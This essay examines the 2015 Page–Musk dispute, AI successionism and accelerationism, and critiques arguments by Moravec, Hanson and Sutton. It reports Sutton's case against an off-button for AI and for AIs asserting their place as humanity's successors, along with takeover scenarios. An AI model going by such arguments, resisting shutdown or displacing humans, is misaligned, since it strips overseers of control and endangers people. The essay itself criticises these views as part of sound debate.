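# Digital utopians and AI-risk advocates: would delaying advanced AI put it in military or rival hands?

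## What did Larry Page and Elon Musk disagree about?

Digital utopianism is the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that it will almost certainly turn out well if people leave it free. The physicist Max Tegmark named the view in *Life 3.0* (2017) and regarded Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and its chief executive in 2015, as its most influential exponent. AI-risk advocates think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and therefore warrants precaution. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, argued their side against Page at a party in July 2015. Page thought that exaggerated fear of AI would either delay a good future or lead the military to take over AI. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have since repeated that complaint, usually adding that delay would give China the lead.

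Everything anyone knows about Page's side of the argument comes from other people, and they don't agree on what he said.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody had built it in 2015, and the two men disagreed about what would happen if somebody did. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Tegmark argues that alignment matters because a superintelligent system, even one that isn't evil, would by definition be very good at achieving its goals, so people should make sure those goals match their own.

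### The night in Napa Valley

Tegmark was a guest at the party, which Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, hosted in California wine country. On 18 July Tegmark and Page talked about their children's taste in books. Over dinner they discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page considered a distraction. Page's debate with Musk began later, after cocktails, and continued into the early hours as more people gathered to watch.

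Page argued that life ought to spread through the galaxy and beyond, and that it could only do so in digital form. He therefore thought digital minds should come next, and that people should let them be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. If people did that, he thought, the outcome was almost certain to be good. According to Tegmark, Page mainly worried that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital utopia or cause a military takeover of AI that would violate Google's slogan, "Don't be evil". Musk kept pressing Page on why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Tegmark doesn't report an answer. The evening became famous because Page at times accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that Musk treated some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon and not carbon.

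Page's worry about the military is a little at odds with his optimism. If generals could ruin the digital future by getting hold of AI, then that future depends on who builds the machines and what they do with them. The two views are formally consistent, because his optimism is conditional on people leaving digital minds free, which an army presumably wouldn't do. But once he grants that the wrong owner could spoil the outcome, Musk can fairly ask why the wrong design couldn't spoil it too.

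Tegmark is the best available witness, but not a neutral one. In 2014 he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose first major goal was to bring AI-safety research into the mainstream, and in January 2015 Musk had pledged to fund its research programme. Still, he writes warmly about Page, calls his defence passionate and eloquent, and notes that Page seemed outnumbered in the discussion by the pool. Tegmark also guessed that if superintelligent digital life engulfs the universe in his own lifetime, it will be because of Page's decisions.

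### The other accounts

Eight years later, *The New York Times* reconstructed the same evening in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). The article drew on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, two of whom had been at the party. It places the argument beside a fire pit on the first night of a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. A vocal cord ailment had reduced Page's voice to a whisper, and some of the 30-odd guests moved closer to listen. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. Page then delivered the insult that Musk later called "the last straw".

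Musk's biographer gives a different account. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, places the debate at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa Valley. Musk argued that without safeguards, AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page considered this "sentimental nonsense", in Isaacson's paraphrase, and asked why consciousness would be worth any less in a machine, if a machine could have it.

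The evidence better supports 2015 as the date of the quarrel. Tegmark was there and names the day, Metz and colleagues agree with him, and Musk himself has since placed the conversation in 2015. Isaacson puts the quarrel earlier and uses it to explain Musk's dismay when he heard at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy DeepMind, the London AI laboratory. Musk tried to put together money to stop the sale and told DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". A quarrel in 2015 can't explain that reaction, because Google announced the purchase in January 2014. But Isaacson also writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively in late-night talks with Page over the years, so they may well have had an earlier argument in which they said many of the same things.

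Musk gave his own version under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded in 2015 with Sam Altman and others, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026), which reports on the first day in court, gives a milder account, in which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and, in Musk's opinion, wasn't taking the risks seriously.

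There are good reasons to treat the extinction remark with caution. Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, as Roytburg notes, and his account of why OpenAI existed depended on OpenAI opposing a reckless Page at Google. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. In cross-examination, Savitt implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, which also calls the story of the insult "oft-told". When Tucker Carlson asked about the insult in 2023, Musk said there had been witnesses, The Christian Post reported. There were, and one of them, Tegmark, confirms that Page used the word. But neither Tegmark nor the *Times* reporters describe Page as indifferent to human extinction.

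The friendship ended over a hire as well as over philosophy. Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists, for OpenAI, and testified that Page never spoke to him again. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* quotes a passage of Isaacson's biography in which Musk says, "Larry felt betrayed and was really mad at me". Musk defended himself by saying that OpenAI would have been unnecessary if Page had been less "cavalier about AI safety".

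Musk and Tegmark describe Page's position differently. In Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Page expects digital minds to turn out well. In Musk's courtroom account, Page doesn't mind even if they lead to human extinction. Both accounts could be accurate, since Musk's question was hypothetical, and someone who is sure that an outcome won't happen may answer carelessly when asked about it at two in the morning. But the two positions call for different replies. Evidence that superintelligence is hard to align would count heavily against Page's forecast that things will go well. It wouldn't change a belief that human extinction is acceptable, because that is a judgement of value. Page would have to be persuaded that the end of humanity is a loss even if something more intelligent carries on.

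The *Times* version makes Page's view even less clear. If humans merge with machines, there is no clean line between the survivors and their successors, so "extinction" may be the wrong word for what he had in mind, though a contest that the best intelligence wins still has losers. In Isaacson's account, Page defends machines on the ground that they could be conscious, but at Tegmark's dinner table he dismissed the subject of consciousness. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the argument that machines' consciousness is worth as much as ours wouldn't apply to successors that felt nothing.

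Later retellings have combined the versions. A *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025, summarised in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, cites *Life 3.0* for Page's argument but adds that people should "let the best minds win", which is much closer to the *Times* version than to Tegmark's. The summary also moves the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out.

### What Page has said in public

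About digital successors Page seems to have said nothing publicly. Musk claimed in 2023 that Page had once talked of building a "digital god", and Page has neither confirmed nor denied Musk's account, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Larry Page?*

Page has said a good deal about AI in general. In an October 2000 interview, which Fortune (2025) quoted again, he described artificial intelligence as "the ultimate version of Google". *Google and AI* (Modha, 2007) records his guess at a scientific meeting in February 2007 that the brain's algorithms weren't all that complicated. *Larry Page on AI* (Battelle, 2007) quotes him that same month saying that AI was "not as far off as many people think". These remarks show that he expected powerful AI fairly early, but not what he thought it should be allowed to do to us.

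An interview from the year before the party, *Where's Google going next?* (Page, 2014), is more telling. Page told the journalist Charlie Rose how delighted he was with DeepMind, where a single program had taught itself to play a set of old video games better than people do. Discussing Edward Snowden, the contractor who had exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, he called it "tremendously disappointing" that the government had done this in secret, and said a democracy couldn't work if Google had to protect its users from their own government. He also thought that if research doctors could see everyone's medical records anonymously, "we'd save 100,000 lives this year", and he feared that worry about privacy would prevent this.

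Neither passage concerns AI, but in them Page expresses distrust of the security state and measures the harm of caution in lives lost. These views closely resemble the two worries that Tegmark heard a year later, which makes Tegmark's report easier to believe.

Another of Page's public remarks from 2014 suggests, contrary to the extinction story, that he cared whether humanity survived. He told Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal", according to Fortune (2023). The remark is weak evidence, because Page was complimenting a friend before their friendship ended.

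### Where the two men stood in the wider debate

Tegmark sorts opinions about AI by when, if ever, people expect machines to match humans at every cognitive task, and by whether they think that will be good for humanity.

Digital utopians mostly expected such machines within twenty to a hundred years and thought a good result was virtually guaranteed. Tegmark counts Page, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Richard Sutton among them. Techno-skeptics weren't worried either, but only because they thought the machines were hundreds of years away. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure such machines wouldn't be built in Tegmark's lifetime, and would not lower that figure to 99%.

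Members of what Tegmark calls the beneficial-AI movement thought that human-level AI might well arrive this century and could turn out well or badly, so early safety research would improve the odds. His prime example is Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Musk, who attended the movement's founding conference in Puerto Rico and paid for research, also belongs to this group. Tegmark uses "Luddites" for people who are convinced the outcome will be bad and oppose AI altogether.

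Page's complaint about delay doesn't depend on digital utopianism. Ng also told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk was a potentially harmful distraction that could slow the field down, and Ng wasn't thinking about digital successors. Nor was the movement Page opposed asking anyone to stop. The open letter from the Puerto Rico conference, which more than eight thousand people signed, asked researchers to aim for beneficial intelligence instead of undirected intelligence. Tegmark compares modest spending on safety research to home insurance, which makes sense for anyone who thinks a fire is possible.

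Musk had gone further than the letter. According to Isaacson, he met President Obama in May 2015, two months before the party, explained the risk and suggested regulation. Savitt asked him in court whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety. It is unclear whether Page knew of the meeting. If he did, he had a specific reason to fear that alarm would bring the government in, although regulation is very different from military control.

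### Three things "takeover" can mean

Page feared a military takeover of AI, in which a military or security state gains control over how people build and use advanced AI. Musk feared an AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes power for itself. "Takeover" can also mean a coup in which a group of people uses AI to seize power over a country. In the chapters that follow, "military takeover" always has Page's meaning.

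Both men's fears appear in the short story that opens *Life 3.0*. A secret team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus. Their chief executive warns that powerful governments would do almost anything to shut the project down or, preferably, steal the code if they found out. The team also keeps Prometheus off the internet in case it breaks out and takes control of its own future. They go ahead anyway, convinced that if they didn't do it first, "someone less idealistic would".

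In the summer of 2015, military use of AI was a current issue for Google. DeepMind's founders had insisted that no buyer use their technology for military purposes, and that an independent board oversee any human-level AI they built. Facebook offered more money but wouldn't accept the conditions, Metz and colleagues report, so DeepMind went to Google. The ethics board met for the first time on 14 August, about a month after the party. A promise by Page's company thus kept DeepMind's work out of military hands, and Google did later take on military work.

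### Four claims in one position

Page's position, in the form in which accelerationists now use it, bundles together four claims that need separate evidence.

One is that succession, the replacement of humans by digital minds as the leading form of intelligent life, would be good, or at least no tragedy. This is a claim about value, and it's the one that provoked the insult.

Another claim is that delaying AI is harmful. For Page, the harm was that delay would postpone the digital utopia. But people who are appalled by the idea of machines succeeding humans can still believe that slower AI means later cures and more deaths, so this claim has spread much further than Page's cosmology.

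Tegmark also reports Page's prediction that alarm about AI would invite the military in, but he gives it only half a sentence and doesn't explain how it would happen. The most likely reading is that the more loudly people describe AI as dangerously powerful, the more a state will want to own it. No other account of the quarrel mentions this worry, so the only evidence that Page held it is Tegmark's summary of what he heard. Whether or not Page made the prediction, it can be checked against what governments have done since.

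The remaining claim, that delay helps rivals, is now the most common, but no account of the quarrel attributes it to Page. The closest argument in *Life 3.0* comes from the fictional team, who have no particular rival in mind. The claim is in some tension with the fear of a military takeover, because a government that believes delay might let a hostile state build superintelligence first has a strong reason to put its own military in charge.

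## Why do some thinkers welcome digital successors?

Page left no written case for succession. Other people had been making one since long before his quarrel with Musk, and it comes down to four premises:

1. A mind can run on any substrate, silicon as well as brain tissue.
2. Digital minds will surpass human ones.
3. Preferring humans simply because they are human is arbitrary.
4. Resisting the change is either futile or wrong.

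Anyone who accepts all four should welcome digital successors, or at least stop fighting them. But the best-known defenders emphasise different parts of the argument. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is the main source of the case that machines can have minds and will eventually have better ones than ours. The inventor Ray Kurzweil agrees on both points but expects humans to join the machines, so he has little need to argue that humans should step aside. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, argues that fear of AI is mostly partiality towards our own kind. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025, argues that succession is inevitable and that people should be proud of it.

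### What would happen to the humans?

Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* (Faster, Please!) quotes his prediction that the human species, "along with the computational technology it created", will be able to change the nature of mortality. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) traces the idea to both Kurzweil and Moravec. In their account, machines become so intelligent that humans can keep up only by moving their own minds into machine bodies, and the resulting society then spreads across the universe. Geraci and Robinson also point out that this story closely follows Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end times, which feature failing bodies and a glorious new world.

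Moravec mostly described digital successors as heirs to human culture. He argued that humans have long been storing more and more of what they know outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, that culture can pass between generations of machines without us, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He expected the human race to be "swept away by the tide of cultural change", and he welcomed this because the machines would be our own "artificial progeny". When asked what was left for people to do, he told Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that he saw "no alternative but retirement" and that the trick was to handle it gracefully.

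Hardly anyone openly advocates violent replacement. Sutton has come closest to tolerating it, though with a major condition. In the *Wall Street Journal* essay on "Cheerful Apocalyptics", which Slashdot excerpts, he was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", that most species go extinct eventually, and that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought it would be OK.

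Each of these outcomes raises a different moral question. If AIs kill people, they wrong those people, however admirable the AIs are in other ways. If humans die out peacefully after a long retirement, this need not wrong anyone, and the question is whether their successors' lives have value. If humans merge with AIs, the question is whether each person remains the same person afterward.

People who support one kind of posthuman future often dislike the others. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that most people in Silicon Valley who want "posthumans" want to become them, and that many of them reject succession by separate AIs. The investor Peter Thiel seems to fit this description. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which Thiel hesitated for a long time over whether the human race should survive,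 said yes, and then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres objects that the word "successionism" spares such people from criticism, even though they too expect our biological species to disappear.

The distinctions also blur in practice. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes drinks in New York after a symposium on building a "worthy successor". A biologist there hoped for a merger with AI but thought that only a select group would make it through, which would amount to replacement for most people. Another guest, a researcher from a large AI company, was content for no humans to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would live on because AIs had learned from human writing.

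People now often confuse succession with a separate idea called handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, uses the term for the plan of letting a benevolent AI direct civilisation while humans live on in comfort. Digital minds would end up in charge under both, but people who favour handover want the AI to rule for humanity's good and don't claim that machines deserve the future more than we do. The idea is controversial within AI companies, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Dario Amodei and Jan Leike of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI have rejected it.

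### Would anybody be at home?

The claim that minds can run on any substrate can be read in two ways, because "mind" can mean intelligence (the ability to work out how to reach goals) or consciousness (having experiences). A sum comes out the same on an abacus and a laptop. If thinking is a kind of information processing, it shouldn't matter what does the processing. AI-risk advocates generally accept this about intelligence, and much of their worry depends on it. They are less sure that an intelligent machine must also be conscious.

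Moravec argued that a robot that moves around in the world has to keep an internal picture of the objects it meets. He took these pictures to be the beginnings of awareness and believed they would develop into "consciousness comparable with that of humans".

However, a system might maintain a model of the world without experiencing anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an economy in which digital workers that drop every unproductive function drive out the rest. If consciousness turned out to be unproductive, competition would remove it. The result could be a society with enormous wealth and brilliant technology but nobody to enjoy them, which Bostrom called a "Disneyland without children." Tegmark takes the same danger seriously in *Life 3.0*, where he argues that conscious beings give the universe its meaning.

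Hanson explains this worry but does little to answer it. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that people who feel more partial to humans tend to place less moral value on AI experiences, and that many of them fear AIs would have no experiences at all. That may be true, but a partial person can still be right. He could better reply that we judge other people to be conscious from how they behave and how they are built, so anyone who refuses to judge machines the same way should have a reason. But there is a reason to treat chatbots differently. A chatbot has learned to talk about feelings from billions of pages that humans wrote about theirs, so it would probably talk that way whether it felt anything or not.

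Some critics would welcome digital heirs under certain conditions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander includes consciousness among his. He notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. He would also be more willing to accept successors that were clearly distinct individuals rather than a hive mind. He doubts that every goal would lead an AI to care about art as well as physics.

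Uncertainty about consciousness especially weakens the most attractive version of the succession argument. Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it for now, according to Vox. If AI could carry the flame further, he asks, why not let it? But anyone who values consciousness that highly should be very reluctant to entrust its future to AI that may not be capable of it, when humans are the one case we're sure of. Faggella's own premises therefore seem to support waiting until someone can tell whether an AI is conscious.

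### Does a better mind want better things?

The forecast that digital minds will surpass ours is the least disputed of the four claims. Moravec expected machines to reach human level by 2040 and pass it by 2050, according to AbeBooks' synopsis of his later book *Robot*. Hanson was more conservative, judging in his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* that AIs were at least decades from replacing humans on most job tasks. By November 2026, Teslo was meeting people in San Francisco who thought AI systems might be building their own successors within months.

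But greater intelligence does not by itself make a successor better, so the succession argument needs a further reason to welcome one. The *Journal* essay found a version of "might makes right" in place of that reason. Sutton's case shows how easily a forecast turns into a recommendation. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the most intelligent things around would inevitably gain resources and power, and that people should think positively about it. The first claim, even if true, does not support the second.

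Bostrom's best-known objection, the orthogonality thesis, targets this gap. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system can still pursue a pointless end. His standard example is a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would understand human ethics better than we do, but would take an interest in the subject only as far as that understanding helped it make paperclips.

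Utopians can reply that an intelligent mind would reflect on its goals and drop the stupid ones, as people do when they grow up. Tegmark thinks there may be hints that more intelligent beings change their goals more readily, in a passage that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. But Tegmark draws the opposite conclusion, because an AI that might outgrow the goal of making paperclips might also outgrow any kindness we had taught it. The utopians' reply works only if reflection leads every mind to the same good values, whatever goals it started with, and nobody has shown that it does.

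Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argued in his essay *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that a good future depends on many separate values, and that losing even one can spoil the rest. An AI that shared nearly all our values but not our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it for ever across the galaxy. If it lacked a concern for conscious experience instead, it might fill the galaxy with things that feel nothing. His argument doesn't require our successors to look or think like us.

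Hanson thinks successors would inherit far more than this. He expects early AIs to share many of our habits, values and styles of thought, because companies will build them to fill jobs that humans now do and to be comfortable for humans to deal with. In the Quillette essay, he lists laughter, friendship, music, law and democracy among the things people are already passing on. Moravec likewise predicted machines that "share our goals and values". Hanson also doesn't believe that one AI will suddenly leap ahead of the rest. He argues that innovation mostly consists of many small gains, so a murderous AI would have to overpower all of humanity and every other AI at once.

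Systems trained on human writing do pick up a great deal of human culture, and Hanson deserves credit for predicting that AIs would be less alien than the paperclip story suggests. It is harder to say which parts of the culture they have picked up. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz records Hanson discussing this with Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI. Grace worried that AIs might just want to make profits. Hanson pointed out that people already want profits. Grace agreed, but said they want profits mostly as a means, and really want other people to like them. An AI could want profits exactly as people do without wanting to be liked at all, and as long as it worked in an office, it might look much the same as an AI that wanted both.

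Hanson's second defence is that law and competition, rather than goodwill, keep the peace among humans and could do the same among AIs. Law and competition protect people who have something to trade or who can call on others to defend their rights. They offer less protection to people who have neither, and his own forecast puts humans in that position once AIs dominate the economy. He partly admits this in Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, where he hopes that displaced minds might retire peacefully and live off their investments, but adds that such hopes are "far from assured" if the world changes fast enough.

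### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Hanson's most original argument is that people who fear digital descendants have similar reasons to fear human ones. Human cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, at about the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. He therefore expects our human descendants to soon have values we would find strange or shocking. They would be "unaligned" and more powerful than we are, and some of us may still be alive to quarrel with them. Yet hardly anyone wants to constrain future humans in advance, so he asks why it should matter so much if our descendants come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting.

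After recording more than a dozen conversations with people on various sides of the question, Hanson suggests in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation for their differences is how far they "other" the AIs, meaning how partial they feel to humans against machines. People who are partial to their own race or nation tend to see outsiders as selfish, deceitful and all alike, and he found the same opinions about AIs among people who fear them. In an earlier Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he attributed part of the reaction to prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and part to fear of change.

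The cluster of opinions is weaker evidence of partiality than Hanson makes it out to be. He says the correlations would be puzzling if partiality weren't driving them. But someone who becomes convinced, on technical grounds, that training can produce an AI with hidden goals will also expect AIs to be more deceptive than humans, more dangerous, and in greater need of control. These opinions would go together because they follow from one another. Hanson grants that causality runs both ways.

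Hanson's comparison with future humans has a different weakness. If our own descendants were going to have values that we'd find horrifying even after careful thought, we would have reason to worry about them too, and no less reason to worry about AI. A person who cares how the future goes might conclude that both human and digital descendants need more of our attention. Parents already spend about twenty years trying to influence their children. Hanson is right that a wish to control the values of everyone who comes later is ugly if it goes far enough, but people can try to influence the next generation without trying to stop its values from changing.

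Hanson also appeals to evolution. He argues that AIs are "literally our descendants" because most of what humans now hand down is culture, and AIs will carry it. Natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, so he considers an instinct to fight AIs a mistake. He compares AI to the settlement of space, where he thinks it would be silly to forbid anyone to leave Earth for fear that space people might outnumber us. The comparison assumes that AIs would be like human descendants in the ways that matter, which critics dispute. Space settlers would be people, with human feelings that nobody had to engineer. Natural selection is also a poor guide to what anyone ought to do, since it works against contraception, which many people use with a clear conscience.

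In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark suggested that humans might feel happy and proud of AI descendants, as parents usually do of a brilliant child. But he wondered how anyone could be sure that the lovable robot children weren't just playing along. Hanson joked in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that his own children had never proved they weren't pretending either, and that he was now going to demand that they did. This answers any demand for absolute guarantees, but it leaves out why parents can manage without them. Children are born with much the same brain as their parents, grow up slowly under their parents' observation, and can't copy themselves a million times.

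Page's word "specieist" is more usually spelled "speciesist". The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer uses it to mean a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He argues that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them, so a pig's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a human. Speciesism is possible only towards beings that have interests. A stone has none, because nothing that happens to it can affect its welfare.

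By that standard, the charge fits some people. Someone who knew a machine could suffer but ignored its suffering because it was made of silicon would be doing what Singer objects to.

The charge of speciesism doesn't fit someone who fears valueless successors. Yudkowsky's objection to a future of endless paperclips, or of clever machinery that feels nothing, would apply equally to biological successors. He is asking whether the successors would have interests worth caring about, which is also Singer's question. The charge also doesn't fit someone who simply objects to people being killed. Living humans have interests too, and equal consideration protects them from stronger and cleverer beings as well as from one another.

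The animal-ethics argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most intelligent minds should win. Singer argued that superior intelligence doesn't entitle humans to exploit animals, any more than it entitles one human to exploit another. By the same reasoning, it doesn't entitle machines to push humans aside. A utopian who would give the future to the most intelligent minds is applying to humans the reasoning that Singer rejected for animals.

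Some people openly prefer humans to digital successors. An online essay, *Why I am not a successionist*, argues for a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if AIs would spread faster and achieve more total well-being. This preference is speciesist in a nearly literal sense, but it isn't obviously wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that loyalty to humanity isn't like racism, and that humans facing a superior species would be entitled to ask one another whose side they were on. Most people think it's fine to love their own children more than other, more talented children. It is less clear that such loyalty can justify any amount of harm to others, and this will become a practical question if AIs turn out to have rich inner lives.

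### Is resistance futile, or wrong?

In Patel's interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is "sort of inevitable". His argument has four steps. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, so there is no consensus about how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

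Patel accepted every step of the argument but still wasn't reassured. He said the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and a Russian who was sick of the tsar would have been wise to ask which kind was coming. Even if AIs counted as part of humanity, he argued, that wouldn't settle the question, because Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a generation of them.

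The steps in the argument are less secure than Patel allowed. A lack of consensus makes it hard to stop a technology everywhere and forever, but people have delayed and redirected technologies without agreeing on how to run the world. Even Hanson, who regrets it, says public fear held back nuclear energy and human genetic engineering for decades. He worries that a clear view of AI's future might lead voters to do the same again. If he's right to worry, public resistance could slow AI.

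It is also odd to call resistance both impossible and immoral, since there is little need to argue against something that cannot succeed. Sutton's moral argument has to hold without the claim that resistance is impossible. At the University of Toronto, he argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and suggested that they might eventually assert their place as our "successors", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. The *Journal* essay quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. In a talk reported in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he proposed "decentralized cooperation" as a sturdier basis for society than a single common purpose.

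Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) offers an answer to the slavery charge. Russell would build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which are not fully certain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to do so is evidence that it was about to make a mistake. Unlike a slave, it would have no purposes of its own for a master to override.

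Hanson calls this mind control, and he has a point when developers retrain a system that already has goals. His point is weaker for a mind that doesn't exist yet, since choosing what to create overrides nobody's wishes. Some people will still find a race of contented servants creepy. But if building superintelligence really would mean choosing between enslaving it and being ruled by it, the obvious conclusion is to put off building it. In his lecture abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton instead advises embracing the next step in the universe's development "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

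His pride rests partly on the claim that AI begins an age of design, in which intelligent beings build others that they understand. Plants, animals and humans, he told Patel, are replicators, able to copy themselves without knowing how they work. Design of this kind would be an advance, but it doesn't describe today's large neural networks, which developers train and then struggle to understand. Patel raised the concern that power might pass very quickly to entities we don't fully understand.

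Towards the end of the interview, the two men came surprisingly close to agreeing. Patel suggested that people could give AIs good values without planning the whole future, just as parents teach honesty without choosing their children's careers. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said this had never stopped anyone from educating a child. Sutton then added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, a condition he called very important.

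That condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position. Most people have never been asked whether they want to be succeeded, and being wiped out by someone else's decision isn't voluntary. If Sutton means it, he must oppose violent replacement outright, whatever he told the *Journal*, and treat even peaceful inheritance as something people may refuse.

### How common is the view?

The *Journal* essay called the view "a niche position in the AI world" with influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told its author that AI researchers often talked this way at dinners and parties, but he thought that few people actually believed it and that those who did were "positioned in stations of great influence". Teslo likewise found that wanting humanity to end didn't seem common in San Francisco, though she had overheard people say that it would be acceptable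 if something better replaced us.

Vox insists that the view isn't fringe. Its main evidence is the New York symposium of September 2025, which drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. It also cites effective accelerationism, the online movement whose founder has professed no special loyalty to biological life. But people attend symposia for many reasons, and Faggella himself told a dissenting speaker that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

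The idea has become easier to express in public. In 2014 Musk tweeted that he hoped humans weren't just "the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. In *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, Ginevra Davis begins with that tweet and embraces the role. Musk seems to have moved partly toward this view too. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October he described the outcome he had warned about as a possible success, with superintelligence spreading beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about safety.

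Estimates of how many people hold this view are mostly impressions. *Why I am not a successionist* says "a large fraction" of the AI-safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently good AI. If true, this is striking, because people who share Page's view accuse that community of paranoia. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's guess that 30 to 40% of the community supports handover, but that is a plan in which humans survive.

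There is no good survey of how many AI researchers would welcome succession. The large surveys cover how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. By using the phrase "as bad as", Grace and colleagues assumed that extinction would be bad. A survey about succession would need to ask respondents whether they agree.

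## Does caution about AI cost lives?

About 170,000 people die every day, and if advanced AI would save many of them, slowing it down means more deaths. Page reasoned this way about medical records in 2014, and accelerationists now apply the same reasoning to AI as a whole, although the founders of effective accelerationism started with an argument from physics.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022. Its best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist and former Google engineer who at first wrote under the name "Beff Jezos". The founders explained their thinking that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

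The founders begin with dissipative adaptation, a theory the physicist Jeremy England developed to help explain how life arose. When an outside source of energy keeps driving a collection of matter, as sunlight drives the chemistry of a pond, the matter may settle into arrangements that absorb the energy well and release it as heat. The founders conclude that the universe favours whatever captures the most usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. They argue that life does this, and does more of it by multiplying, and that intelligence helps living things find more energy. They see companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources to whoever uses them best, as a kind of intelligence. They therefore think people should follow the "will of the universe" by building bigger and smarter civilisations.

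Even if every factual step in the e/acc reading of England were right, it wouldn't follow that we should do what nature favors. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long critique of that reading, points out that a great many infants died of natural causes before medicine intervened, and nobody feels obliged to accept those deaths because they were natural.

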